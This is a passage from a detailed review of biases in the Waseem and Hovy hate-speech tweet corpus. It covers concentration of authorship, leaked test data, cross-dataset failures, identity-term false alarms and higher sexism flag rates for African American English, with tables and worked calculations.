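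Wiegand and colleagues then measured how much the detector's score within the corpus depends on such words. From the 100 words with the highest PMI, they picked 25 that they thought had nothing to do with abuse and deleted them from the tweets. The F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, a large drop for removing about 0.2% of the vocabulary. This drop is a lower bound on the effect of biased words, since the researchers did not look for them beyond the first 100. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered the F1 to 76.3. This result is harder to interpret because some of the search terms are insults, and a good detector should do worse without them. Other search terms are not insults but were still linked to one label. For example, the hashtags "WomenAgainstFeminism" and "gamergate" both come from arguments about feminism, but the first was associated with abusive tweets and the second with harmless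 ones.

The corpus contains a lot of tweets about sport, even though none of the 17 search terms relates to it. This is probably because the tweets came from particular accounts.

### The three accounts

Author bias arises when a few accounts supply most of the examples of a label, so that the label becomes linked to those accounts' style or subjects. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account, "Vile Islam", wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, about 99%. "Yes You're Sexist" wrote 1,320 of the sexist tweets and "Male Tears #4648" wrote 948, together over 70%. "Vile Islam" had the third-highest count of sexist tweets, with 50, and no other account wrote more than 10. Together, these three accounts wrote more than four fifths of all the hateful tweets.

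The account "Yes You're Sexist", a prolific source of tweets labelled sexist in the corpus, may have been retweeting sexist remarks to shame the people who made them. HuffPost UK's *'Yes, You're Sexist' Twitter Account Kicks Misogyny In The Balls* describes an account of that name in the week after Marion Bartoli won Wimbledon in July 2013. It retweeted people who began a sentence with "I'm not sexist but" or something similar, to shame them, and its profile stated that retweets were not endorsements. The article predates the corpus and doesn't mention it, so the identification depends on the matching name, but the description fits the data well. There seems to be no comparable description of "Male Tears #4648", and the name alone doesn't show whether that account exposed sexist remarks or made them.

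Besides searching for their 17 terms, Waseem and Hovy probably downloaded old posts from some of the prolific users they had noticed. In a copy of the corpus that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, one tweet labelled sexism is a retweet of somebody who wrote "I'm not sexist but I hate hearing the female football sports casters". It contains none of the search terms, and its ID number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to November 2013. A tweet about *My Kitchen Rules* in the same copy dates from March 2015. Waseem and Hovy collected their tweets over two months, and Twitter's public search service returned only recent ones, so a search probably would not have found the older tweet.

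If so, the search terms and the accounts affected the corpus in different ways. A search for "MKR" brings in tweets from anyone discussing the programme, including people with nothing nasty to say about it. For example, the Hugging Face copy includes the tweet "Ive missed gay lloyd.. #MKR", labelled neither racist nor sexist. An account that collects sexist remarks about football commentators brings in those remarks but no ordinary football talk to compare them with. Waseem and Hovy's safeguard was that harmless tweets would use the same words as the racist and sexist ones, which could only work for subjects they had searched for.

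A tweet can be correctly labelled sexist even if the account reposted the remark to expose it. "I hate hearing the female football sports casters" is sexist whoever repeats it, and the detector is supposed to classify the text. The problem arises when the labels are used to draw conclusions about the people who posted the tweets. Waseem and Hovy hoped that if users who promote hate speech were identified early, outreach programmes could reach them before they moved from words to action. If the two accounts called "Yes You're Sexist" are the same, a program that ranked users by their number of sexist tweets in this corpus would put a campaigner against sexism at the top.

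Several researchers have nevertheless given detectors information about tweet authors and reported large gains. Mishra and colleagues built a profile of each author from who followed whom on Twitter. Adding these profiles to a detector based on sequences of characters raised its F1 for sexism from 72.1 to 82.5. A detector that used only the profiles, without the tweet's text, scored 70.9.

Mishra and colleagues explain this by noting that many of the sexist authors were closely connected, and they suggest that a profile can substitute for the conversation around a tweet. That is plausible for a tweet such as "Just 'her body' right?", whose sexism label makes little sense without context. But the profile-only detector found 75% of the sexist tweets, and recognising just two accounts would have found over 70%. For racism, the profile-only detector scored only 0.6 out of 100. About 400 authors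 had no connections to anyone else in the corpus, and Mishra and colleagues gave them all the same blank profile. If "Vile Islam" was one of them, the detector could not distinguish it from the others.

### Why the counts differ

Studies give slightly different figures for how concentrated the authorship is.

| Study | Tweets in its copy | Accounts with racist tweets | Accounts with sexist tweets | Largest account's share of racist tweets |
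|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | 9 | 613 | – |
| Mishra and colleagues | 16,202 | 5 | 527 | – |
| Wiegand and colleagues | 16,165 | – | – | 99% |
| Arango and colleagues | 14,949 | 8 | 491 | 96% |

Most of the variation comes from the shrinking copies of the corpus, but not all of it. Arango and colleagues had a smaller copy than Mishra and colleagues, yet found more racist authors in it. Suspended accounts may have come back, or the two groups may have differed in how they treated the eight tweets that carry both labels. Arango and colleagues also give looser figures elsewhere in their paper, such as "more than 90%" for the largest racist account, and put the largest sexist account at 40% in one place and 44% in another.

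Arango and colleagues calculate that two accounts produced 65% of the hateful tweets (Wiegand and colleagues' counts give about 64%), and remark that this concentration is not evident from the original description of the dataset. That is fair for the sexist tweets, since their 613 authors sound like a broad sample. But the description also reported that nine users had sent 1,972 racist tweets, which was a clear warning.

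### What is left when the authors change

Leaked test data helped two published systems score above 93 on this corpus, and the leak in Agrawal and Awekar's system was probably worse than Arango and colleagues thought. Agrawal and Awekar had tripled every hateful tweet before splitting the data into training and test sets. If each copy has a 15% chance of going into the test set, the chance that a hateful tweet has copies in both sets is 3 × 0.15 × 0.85, or 38%. From this, Arango and colleagues conclude that a program that only memorized its training tweets would find 38% of the hateful test tweets and score an average F1 of 66. But nearly all of the other 62% have no copies in the test set, so the program cannot miss them. It would miss a hateful copy in the test set only if the other two copies were there too, which happens about 2% of the time (0.15²), so it would score about 99.

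Fixing the leaks does not remove author bias, because the same accounts still appear in both training and test data. Arango and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. Imagine a program that recognises only two accounts. It calls every tweet from the largest racist account racist, every tweet from the largest sexist account sexist, and everything else harmless. They report that it would score 87. The calculation, using their shares of 96% and 44%, goes like this:

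| Class | Share of corpus | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 12% | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| Sexism | 20% | 100 | 44 | 61 |
| Neither | 68% | 85 | 100 | 92 |

The average weighted by class size is 87, and the plain average is 84, although the paper gives 87 for both. If the program also recognised the second sexist account, the plain average would rise to about 93, based on Wiegand and colleagues' counts. The calculation assumes that each account's tweets all have the same label, which is not quite true because "Vile Islam" has some tweets in the sexism class. Still, a program that ignores the text of the tweets could get a score that once looked like the state of the art.

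No one has shown that the real systems worked this way, but Arango and colleagues tested how well two of them could tell hateful tweets from the rest when the tweets came from new authors. They used three different splits of the data, each with no author in both the training and test sets. Badjatiya and colleagues' system averaged an F1 of 23.5 for hateful tweets and found 15.4% of them. Agrawal and Awekar's averaged 6.7 and found 3.5%. On the same splits, a program that flagged every tweet as hateful would have averaged an F1 of about 68.

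These numbers don't isolate the effect of knowing the author. The largest racist account was in the training data every time, so the test sets contained hardly any racism. In one split, the training data included every sexist author except the most prolific, so nearly all the hateful test tweets came from that one account. If it was the "Yes, You're Sexist" account that HuffPost UK describes, the systems had to recognise remarks by hundreds of different people, on subjects that may have been rare in the training data. The experiment shows that the systems did not learn to recognise sexism in general, but it doesn't separate author bias from topic bias as causes of the failure, because changing the authors also changed the topics.

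### Scores on other datasets

Testing a detector on tweets that somebody else collected is another way to find out what it has learned. Wiegand and colleagues trained a detector on each of their six datasets and tested it on the others. The table gives the average F1 over the two classes.

| Other dataset | Trained on Waseem and Hovy, tested on the other | Trained on the other, tested on Waseem and Hovy |
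|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments (Kaggle) | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Founta and colleagues, Twitter | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Razavi and colleagues, mixed sources | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Warner and Hirschberg, mixed sources | 61.7 | 61.8 |
| Kumar and colleagues, Facebook | 55.2 | 59.2 |

The same kind of detector had scored 80.5 when tested within the corpus. A program that never flags anything would score 46 on Founta and colleagues' tweets, so 60.9 is not much better. Detectors trained on the Wikipedia comments and tested on Founta and colleagues' tweets, or the reverse, scored about 85, even though the texts come from different websites.

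Other researchers found the same weakness. Arango and colleagues trained the two neural systems on the whole corpus and tested them on 9,000 tweets about women and immigrants from the SemEval 2019 competition. The systems' F1 scores for hateful tweets were 21.1 and 21.6. Arango and colleagues also cite Gröndahl and colleagues, who got F1 scores of 33 and 47 when they applied Badjatiya and colleagues' system to two other Twitter datasets. Samory and colleagues concluded more generally that sexism detectors rely on a very narrow set of verbal cues and do poorly on examples from elsewhere.

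One objection is that the datasets define abuse differently, so a detector trained to spot racism and sexism should not be expected to flag every insult on Wikipedia. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's results suggest that definitions matter. They trained a detector on Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had judged to be toxic, meaning rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion. It caught 94% of the tweets that Founta and colleagues' annotators had called abusive, but only 35% of Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets and 26% of the sexist ones. It caught all the tweets that consisted of open profanity. So the Waseem and Hovy labels cover much that other people's idea of toxicity leaves out. Some of this is subtle prejudice, and some is probably tweets, like the one about lemon tarts, that few others would call sexist.

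Different definitions can't explain the football test, however. No definition of abuse covers 70% of tweets about sport.

### Limiting each author to 250 tweets

Arango and colleagues tried to repair the corpus by keeping at most 250 tweets per author in each class. This left 5,576 tweets, of which 1,490 were hateful. Since a few authors still dominated the hateful class, the researchers added hateful tweets from a dataset Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, applying the same limit. The new training set had 7,006 tweets, less than half as many as the original corpus, and 2,920 of them were hateful.

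With no author in both training and test data, the two systems now scored 69.3 and 74.2 for hateful tweets, compared with 23.5 and 6.7 on the original corpus. They also did better on the SemEval tweets, which Arango and colleagues present as evidence that the distribution of authors matters. Readers can also calculate from their tables how many harmless tweets the systems flagged.

| Tested on SemEval 2019 | F1 for hateful tweets | Hateful tweets found | Harmless tweets flagged |
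|---|---|---|---|
| Badjatiya and colleagues' system, original corpus | 21.1 | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| The same, repaired corpus | 52.8 | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| Agrawal and Awekar's system, original corpus | 21.6 | 13.2% | 6.5% |
| The same, repaired corpus | 62.3 | 87.3% | 67.5% |
| Flagging everything | 59.2 | 100% | 100% |

The repaired systems find many more hateful tweets, but they also flag most of the harmless ones, far more than before. One scores lower than a program that flags everything, and the other only slightly higher. The average F1 over both classes did rise, from about 47 to 51.6 for one system and 54.1 for the other.

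It is also unclear which change was responsible, because Arango and colleagues limited the number of tweets per author and added new data at the same time. The share of hateful tweets in training also rose from 32% to 42%, which by itself tends to make a detector flag more tweets. Testing each change separately would have helped to distinguish these effects.

### Why not sample at random?

Waseem and Hovy had a good reason not to label a random sample of tweets. Two people could not have labelled enough by hand to find many hateful ones. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate by Founta and colleagues that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. Waseem and Hovy would have had to label about 178,000 tweets at the higher rate, or over five million at the lower, to find 5,355 hateful ones, the number in their corpus.

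Focused sampling also finds abuse that other methods tend to miss. Only 44% of the hateful tweets in the Waseem and Hovy corpus contain a word from a list of abusive words, compared with 76% in Founta and colleagues' dataset. A detector needs examples of prejudice without swear words to learn to recognise it. The low figure may partly reflect an overly broad sexism label, but the anti-Muslim tweets show that the method finds hostility expressed in ordinary words.

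Searching by topic does not always do as much damage as it did here. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, pointed out that Wiegand and colleagues had compared datasets from different websites, so the differences might come from the websites rather than the sampling. They took two large collections of comments and drew samples of 20,000 from each, either at random or by searching for words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". Detectors were worse at recognising abuse in the topic samples, where the F1 for abusive comments fell from 65.6 to 52.0 in one collection and from 33.7 to 28.9 in the other. But scores differed more between the two collections than between the two sampling methods, and topic searches did not consistently bring in more abuse. These results usefully correct the general claim about sampling, but they have little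 bearing on the findings about football or the three accounts, which come from the Waseem and Hovy corpus itself.

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, used a compromise between random and focused sampling called pooling, which they borrowed from search-engine research. They collected a large random sample of tweets and ran many detectors over it, each trained on one of five older datasets. They then kept every tweet that at least one detector scored as likely enough to be hateful, and drew tweets at random from this pool for people to label. About 14% turned out to be hateful, several times the rate in a random sample. Only 7 of the 9,534 users had more than two tweets in the dataset, so it was not dominated by a few accounts.

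Pooling depends on the detectors that choose the tweets, and one of the five older datasets was Waseem and Hovy's. A detector trained on it would presumably have nominated many harmless tweets about football. That does less harm here than in a finished detector, because people label the tweets afterwards and the original corpus lacked harmless football tweets. The bigger risk is that hate speech none of the detectors recognises never reaches an annotator. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the dependence on older datasets and suggest active learning as an alternative, in which people label a few tweets, a detector trained on those picks the next ones to label, and the cycle repeats. When they simulated this on their own dataset, it found about 80% of the hateful tweets after half of all the tweets had been labelled. But the simulation could only choose from tweets that pooling had already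 selected, so it could not test whether active learning would find the hate speech that pooling misses.

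## Do detectors trained on the corpus flag ordinary talk about women and Islam?

Detectors trained on the corpus's sexism labels flag harmless test sentences about women more often than the same sentences about men. The evidence about Islam is less direct. One detector whose racist training examples were mostly about Muslims labeled a tenth of the harmless test tweets as racist, but the published figures do not show what those tweets were about. Detectors of this kind also miss a lot of sexism that uses different wording.

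### How an identity term becomes evidence of abuse

An identity term is a word that names a group of people, such as "woman", "gay" or "Muslim". These words are not insults, but people who attack a group usually name it, so the words can be much more common in abusive posts than elsewhere. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this in comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of all comments were toxic, so the share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" was

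P(toxic | "gay") = (3% × 9.6%) / 0.5% = 58%

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted the comments directly and got 57.4% of 868.

Early detectors trained on this data gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". These detectors were neural networks, which can in principle learn that a word is harmless in some sentences and hostile in others, but only by getting harmless examples wrong during training. They had fewer than 400 harmless comments containing "gay" to learn from, so treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity worked well enough in training.

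Gendered words are similarly linked to the sexism label in the Waseem and Hovy corpus. Samory and colleagues tested a rule that labels a tweet sexist if it contains any word from a list of gendered words, such as "mother" or "waitress". The rule, which requires no training, had an average F1 of 73 on a dataset made from the corpus and Jha and Mamidi's "benevolent" tweets, with the original labels.

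Better labels only partly solve the problem. Samory and colleagues trained a logistic regression detector on crowdworkers' new labels for these tweets. The name "Kat", a strong sign of sexism in Waseem and Hovy's own detector, now counted as evidence against sexism, with a weight of −1.07. But "girl" still had the second-highest weight toward sexism (2.94), behind "sexist" (3.83) and just ahead of the retweet marker "rt" (2.89).

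### The template test

Ordinary test tweets don't reveal this bias well. If "girl" appears mostly in sexist tweets in the test set, as it does in the training set, relying on the word raises a detector's score.

Dixon and colleagues wrote template sentences with a gap for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and others toxic ("I hate all …"). Filling the gaps with a long list of terms gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if a detector makes more mistakes with "gay" than with "tall", the difference must come from the term itself.

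They summarised the result as the false positive equality difference:

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|, summed over all terms t

FPR is the false positive rate over all the harmless template sentences, and FPR_t is the rate for those containing term t. A score of 0 means the detector wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often for every term. A matching score for false negatives compares how often the detector misses toxic sentences containing each term. Both scores are sums over the terms, so they tend to grow with the number of terms, and scores from tests with different term lists are not comparable.

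### "You are a good woman"

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied the template test to detectors trained on tweets from the corpus. They combined the corpus with the smaller set that Waseem published later in 2016 and left out the racist tweets, which left about 18,000 tweets. By their count, 33% of these were sexist.

Their templates included "You are a (adjective) (identity term)" and "Being (identity term) is (adjective)". They filled these with pairs of terms such as "man" and "woman", and with offensive words ("disgusting", "stupid") and inoffensive ones ("nice", "great"). This produced 1,152 sentences in 576 pairs.

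Park and colleagues report that a detector classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. A simple detector that adds up the weights of words could make the same error while passing "You are a good man". In an example with invented weights, the shared words and the starting value together contribute −1.0 to both sentences, "man" adds 0.4 and "woman" adds 1.4. The scores are then −0.6 for the man and 0.4 for the woman, which correspond to probabilities of 0.35 and 0.60. With a cut-off of one half, the detector flags only the sentence about the woman.

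To get from single pairs to the published score, suppose that 288 of the 576 pairs are harmless, and that the detector flags 115 of the sentences with female terms and 43 of those with male terms. The false positive rates are 39.9% and 14.9%, and the overall rate is 27.4%. Then

FPED = |27.4% − 39.9%| + |27.4% − 14.9%| = 25.0%

This equals the difference between the two rates, 39.9% − 14.9%. That is always true for two groups of equal size, so Park and colleagues' scores can be read as gaps in percentage points, although they do not publish the separate rates for men and women.

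They tested three kinds of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) detects short runs of words that indicate a class. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the sentence word by word and updates a running summary. The third kind is a GRU with attention, which gives some words more weight than others. Each network represented words as vectors (lists of numbers) that either started out random or came from earlier training on Wikipedia (FastText) or Google News (word2vec). The table shows the gap in false positive rates, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

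| | Random vectors | FastText | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 24.9 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| GRU | 13.6 | 28.4 | 25.4 |
| GRU with attention | 21.9 | 36.5 | 30.6 |

The bias was towards female terms in every case. It was larger with pre-trained vectors, and Park and colleagues link this difference to earlier findings of gender stereotypes in such vectors. The bias may also have been larger because these vectors place related words close together, so what a network learns about "girl" also affects rarer words such as "female".

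The gaps for offensive sentences were about as large, from 13 to 32 points, presumably because the detectors missed more of the insults aimed at men. So a female term seems to have raised the chance of a flag by a similar amount in kind and nasty sentences, as we would expect if the detectors reacted to the term and largely ignored the rest of the sentence.

Their AUC results support the same conclusion. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random abusive text a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detectors' AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on held-out tweets but only between 0.54 and 0.66 on the templates. The drop is partly due to the test, which counts sentences like "You are a stupid man" as abusive. Few people would call that sentence sexist, so a sexism detector is right not to flag it. This problem doesn't affect the gap on harmless sentences.

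Zhang and colleagues point out that the equality difference ignores accuracy. A detector that flags every sentence scores a perfect 0. The smallest gap in the table, 13.6 points, belongs to the detector with the lowest AUC on the templates (0.54), so it may be small only because that detector was close to guessing.

Park and colleagues also trained the same networks on Founta and colleagues' tweets, which annotators had labelled for abuse in general. With this training data, the gap was never more than 4.5 points. Founta and colleagues' labels suit the templates better, which probably helped keep the gap small, but the comparison shows that the networks and templates do not produce a large gap by themselves. The sexist tweets and their labels must be a big part of the cause.

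### False alarms for racism

Park and colleagues left out the racist tweets, so their test doesn't cover Islam. The most useful evidence on Islam is an error table in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2020). Mozafari and colleagues merged the same two sets of tweets, including the racist ones, and used them to train a detector based on BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on Wikipedia and books. They tested it on about a tenth of the tweets, which they had held back from training.

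| Label in the corpus | Detector: racism | Detector: sexism | Detector: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 169 | 2 | 39 | 210 |
| Sexism | 0 | 362 | 53 | 415 |
| Neither | 133 | 22 | 1,160 | 1,315 |
| Total | 302 | 386 | 1,252 | 1,940 |

The detector wrongly flagged 155 of the 1,315 harmless tweets. It classified 133 of those 155 as racist, even though the data contain about twice as many sexist tweets as racist ones. Only 169 of the 302 tweets it classified as racist (56%) were labeled racist in the data, while 94% of its sexist classifications matched the label.

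The detector's overall score doesn't show this. Mozafari and colleagues report an F1 of 88 and call it a macro average, meaning the plain average over the classes. From the table, the F1 is 66 for racism and 90 for each of the other two classes, which gives a plain average of 82. The reported 88 matches the average weighted by class size, in which racism counts for only 11%.

Mozafari and colleagues also looked for the pairs of neighbouring words most closely tied to each class, using a version of pointwise mutual information that gives more weight to frequent pairs. The top pairs for racism contained words such as "islam" and "muslims", and those for sexism contained "women", "feminism" and "sexist". A detector trained on these tweets may therefore learn to treat a mention of Muslims as a sign of racism, even though some harmless tweets mention them too.

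The table does not show how many of the 133 tweets mention Islam, so they may not all have been ordinary remarks about it. Some may be hostile tweets that Waseem and Hovy missed, since their outside reviewer never checked the "neither" labels. Others may reflect disagreements between the annotators of the two merged sets. Someone would have to read them to find out. The false positive rate of 10% also applies only to tweets collected like these, which mention Islam far more often than most tweets do.

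### Sexism without the usual words

A detector that relies on particular words will also miss abuse that doesn't use them. Samory and colleagues tested this with 764 statements from psychologists' questionnaires, 536 of which express sexist attitudes in polite language, such as "Men are better leaders than women." A logistic regression detector trained on the original labels of the corpus and of the "benevolent" tweets had an average F1 of 42 on these statements, compared with about 50 for random guessing.

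An average F1 combines misses and false alarms, so this doesn't mean that the detector missed most of the sexist statements. The statements are also hard to classify, and even the best detector trained on the questionnaires scored only 72.

In a second test, Samory and colleagues asked crowdworkers to make sexist tweets harmless by changing as few words as possible. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually as smart as men". A detector trained on the relabelled tweets scored about 90 on ordinary test tweets but below 70 when the edited versions replaced the harmless tweets in that set. If it still found 90% of the sexist tweets, it must have flagged at least about half of the edited ones.

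In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained a BERT detector on Samory and colleagues' data and tested it on 2,224 real tweets from another dataset, all of which contained gendered words. It flagged 16% of the harmless tweets and missed 64% of the sexist ones. After they added edited tweets to the training data, it missed only 33% of the sexist tweets but flagged 37% of the harmless ones. This is only indirect evidence about the Waseem and Hovy corpus, because that corpus supplied roughly a fifth of the sexist training tweets, and those had been relabelled.

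False alarms and missed insults can harm the same people. Suppose a woman writes "As a woman in sport, I'm tired of sexist jokes", and a man replies "Back to the kitchen, love". Her tweet contains "woman", "sport" and "sexist", which are all associated with the sexism label in the corpus. His reply contains none of these words, and "love" counted against sexism in Samory and colleagues' detector. A detector that depends on these words could flag her complaint and miss his insult. Changing the score needed to flag a tweet wouldn't help, because a cut-off low enough to catch his reply would flag even more tweets like hers.

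A detector may also flag people who quote abuse to object to it. In *AAA*, Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021) quoted abusive tweets from the merged corpus inside sentences that report them without agreeing, such as "Here is what she said: … Bigotry in action." A BERT detector classed only 35% of the results as not abusive. It had failed to recognise 31% of the same tweets as abuse without the added text, so the objection raised the share it let through by only four percentage points.

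### Do the results hold for real posts?

People rarely tweet template sentences such as "Being female is nice". These sentences are also very short, so one identity term can determine the classification, whereas the other words in a longer tweet may outweigh it. Park and colleagues' gap of 14 to 37 points is therefore good evidence that the detectors learned to associate female terms with sexism, but it is not an estimate of how many more real posts about women they would wrongly flag.

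Artificial tests can exaggerate the problem. Sen and colleagues also ran their detector on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech detectors. It flagged 32% of the harmless cases with gendered words, twice the rate for real tweets with such words.

Artificial test sentences can also make a detector look better than it is. Calabrese and colleagues' BERT detector classified 97% of HateCheck's neutral statements about groups of people as harmless. It did the same for 92% of the harmless tweets in its own test data, but for only 50% after the researchers added up to five group names to those tweets as hashtags. One altered tweet, about a cooking programme, reads "I have a few favourites #mkr #black #transgender". On the same test, a simpler detector based on word counts fell from 95% to 80%. These tweets are closer to the training data than HateCheck's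 sentences are, but they are still somewhat artificial, since people rarely add unrelated group names to their tweets.

Four of the five people who devised the original template test later helped build a large test set of real online comments for *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). A similar test for the Waseem and Hovy corpus would need new tweets that mention women or Muslims, chosen at random like the 500 tweets about sport that Wiegand and colleagues used.

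Even that would only measure how detectors treat posts about women, not posts by women. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) studied authors in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*. They combined Waseem's two sets with Founta and colleagues' tweets and used software to guess each author's gender from their profile photo. The ten words that best predicted a female author included "adorable", "yoga" and "stressed", but no word for women. A detector could therefore be biased against sentences containing "woman" without flagging women's tweets more often than men's, or the other way round.

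## Do detectors trained on the corpus flag African American English more often?

Detectors trained on the corpus label tweets in African American English sexist more often than other American tweets. In the main test, a detector labelled 8.3% of black-aligned tweets sexist, compared with 4.8% of white-aligned ones. Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets come from users whose wording a statistical model links to mostly Black or mostly white neighbourhoods; the users' race is unknown. In the same test, the detector labelled white-aligned tweets racist more often than black-aligned ones. Nobody has checked how many of the sexism flags were wrong.

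### Linking wording to neighbourhoods

Twitter users rarely state their race, and many use invented names. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, therefore used location. They took tweets from 2013 that carried map coordinates and matched each one to its census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 residents. The census gives the shares of residents who are non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian, and they averaged each of these four shares over a user's tweets. To keep the data close to casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and accounts with 1,000 or more followers. That left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

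A neighbourhood is a poor guide to how one resident writes, so the model also uses the words. It learns four vocabularies, one for each census group, and assigns every word in a tweet to one of them. The chance that a word belongs to vocabulary k is proportional to

(how common the word is in vocabulary k) × (n_k + 10 × s_k)

where n_k is the number of other words in the tweet that the model has assigned to k, and s_k is the author's census share for that group. The neighbourhood therefore counts for as much as ten words, and the average tweet has about nine.

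For example, an author whose neighbourhoods are 60% Black and 40% white might post a one-word tweet. If the word is equally common in both vocabularies, it has a 60% chance of belonging to the Black-associated one. If it is ten times as common in the Black-associated vocabulary, the chance is 0.6 × 10 / (0.6 × 10 + 0.4), or 94%. If it is only a fifth as common there, the chance falls to 23%. The model goes through all the words hundreds of times, updating the vocabularies along the way. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can still get a low score if its words are typical of other places.

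Blodgett and colleagues then checked whether the Black-associated vocabulary resembled AAE as linguists describe it. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in it as in the other vocabularies, and "iont" ("I don't") was about 930 times as common. Although the model does not account for grammar, the Black-aligned users also used the habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", about 12 times as often as the white-aligned users. The two groups therefore seem to differ in dialect. Blodgett and colleagues are more cautious about race, and call the census shares a "rough proxy" for an author's likely background.

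Davidson and colleagues used this model for their audit of hate-speech datasets. They took their cut-off and the word "aligned" from *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), a later paper by Blodgett and O'Connor. A user counts as black-aligned if the Black-associated vocabulary has an average share of at least 0.80 across that user's tweets and the Hispanic- and Asian-associated vocabularies have a combined share of no more than 0.10. The same rule defines white-aligned users, using the white-associated vocabulary. The resulting sample had 1.1 million black-aligned and 14.5 million white-aligned tweets. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this method leaves out people who often switch between AAE and standard English.

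### The audit of five datasets

Davidson and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of five Twitter datasets. One was a copy of the Waseem and Hovy corpus with 16,849 tweets. The others were:

- Waseem's later set of 6,909 tweets, with the activists' labels.
- A 2017 set by Davidson and other collaborators, in which crowdworkers labelled 24,783 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of hate speech, as hate speech, offensive or neither.
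- A 2017 set by Golbeck and colleagues, who used ten keywords and phrases to find 20,360 tweets and labelled each one as harassment or not.
- Founta and colleagues' 2018 set of 91,951 tweets, a random sample topped up with negative tweets containing Hatebase terms, which crowdworkers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

All five detectors used logistic regression on single words and phrases of up to three words. Davidson and colleagues expected any bias to come mainly from the training data, so they saw little need for a more sophisticated detector. They also avoided pre-trained word vectors, which can add biases of their own.

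They estimated the flag rates by bootstrap sampling. For each detector, they drew 1,000 tweets at random from each group, recorded the share in each class, and repeated this 1,000 times. The averages are in the table.

| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.51 |
| | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 |
| Waseem, activists' labels | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.00 |
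| | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 |
| | Both | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.12 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 |
| | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 |
| | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 |
| | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.85 |

(Davidson and colleagues computed the ratios from unrounded rates.) All the differences are statistically significant except the one for racism with the activists' labels. Significance means little here, because a thousand samples of a thousand tweets amount to a million draws from each group, and with so many draws even a tiny difference is significant. The sizes of the differences are more informative. Out of every 1,000 tweets from each group, the detector trained on the Waseem and Hovy corpus flags 35 more black-aligned tweets than white-aligned ones as sexist.

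The ratio is higher with the activists' labels, but the detector flags far fewer tweets, so the difference is only about 11 per 1,000 tweets. Davidson and colleagues take this as a sign that activists may have biases similar to those of academics and crowdworkers. I'm wary of that conclusion because the activists' tweets came from the same collection as Waseem and Hovy's, and the topics in that collection could produce a similar gap whoever assigned the labels.

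The racism result is the reverse of the others, as Davidson and colleagues expected, since white people often direct racist abuse at African Americans. But the rates are so low that the result is weak evidence. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the detector flags so few tweets as racist because most of its racist training examples are about Muslims. Across both of Waseem's datasets, only 10 tweets contain the n-word spelled with a final "-a", and 4 with "-er".

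### Tweets containing two keywords

The gap could reflect how often each group uses certain words. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with samples of 100 tweets that all contained a particular keyword.

One keyword was "n*gga", a spelling that many African Americans use innocuously and a well-known source of false alarms. It appears in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues expected a good detector to treat it as worse in white-aligned tweets.

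The other was "b*tch", a sexist slur that people also use casually. It appears in 1.7% of black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of white-aligned ones.

| Training data and class | N-word: black-aligned | N-word: white-aligned | Gendered slur: black-aligned | Gendered slur: white-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 14.7% | 10.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| Waseem, sexism | 4.0% | 2.6% | 34.9% | 29.0% |
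| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 57.8% | 64.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 41.8% | 34.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Golbeck, harassment | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Founta, hateful | 91.2% | 93.0% | 7.4% | 2.7% |
| Founta, abusive | 8.6% | 6.7% | 92.5% | 96.8% |

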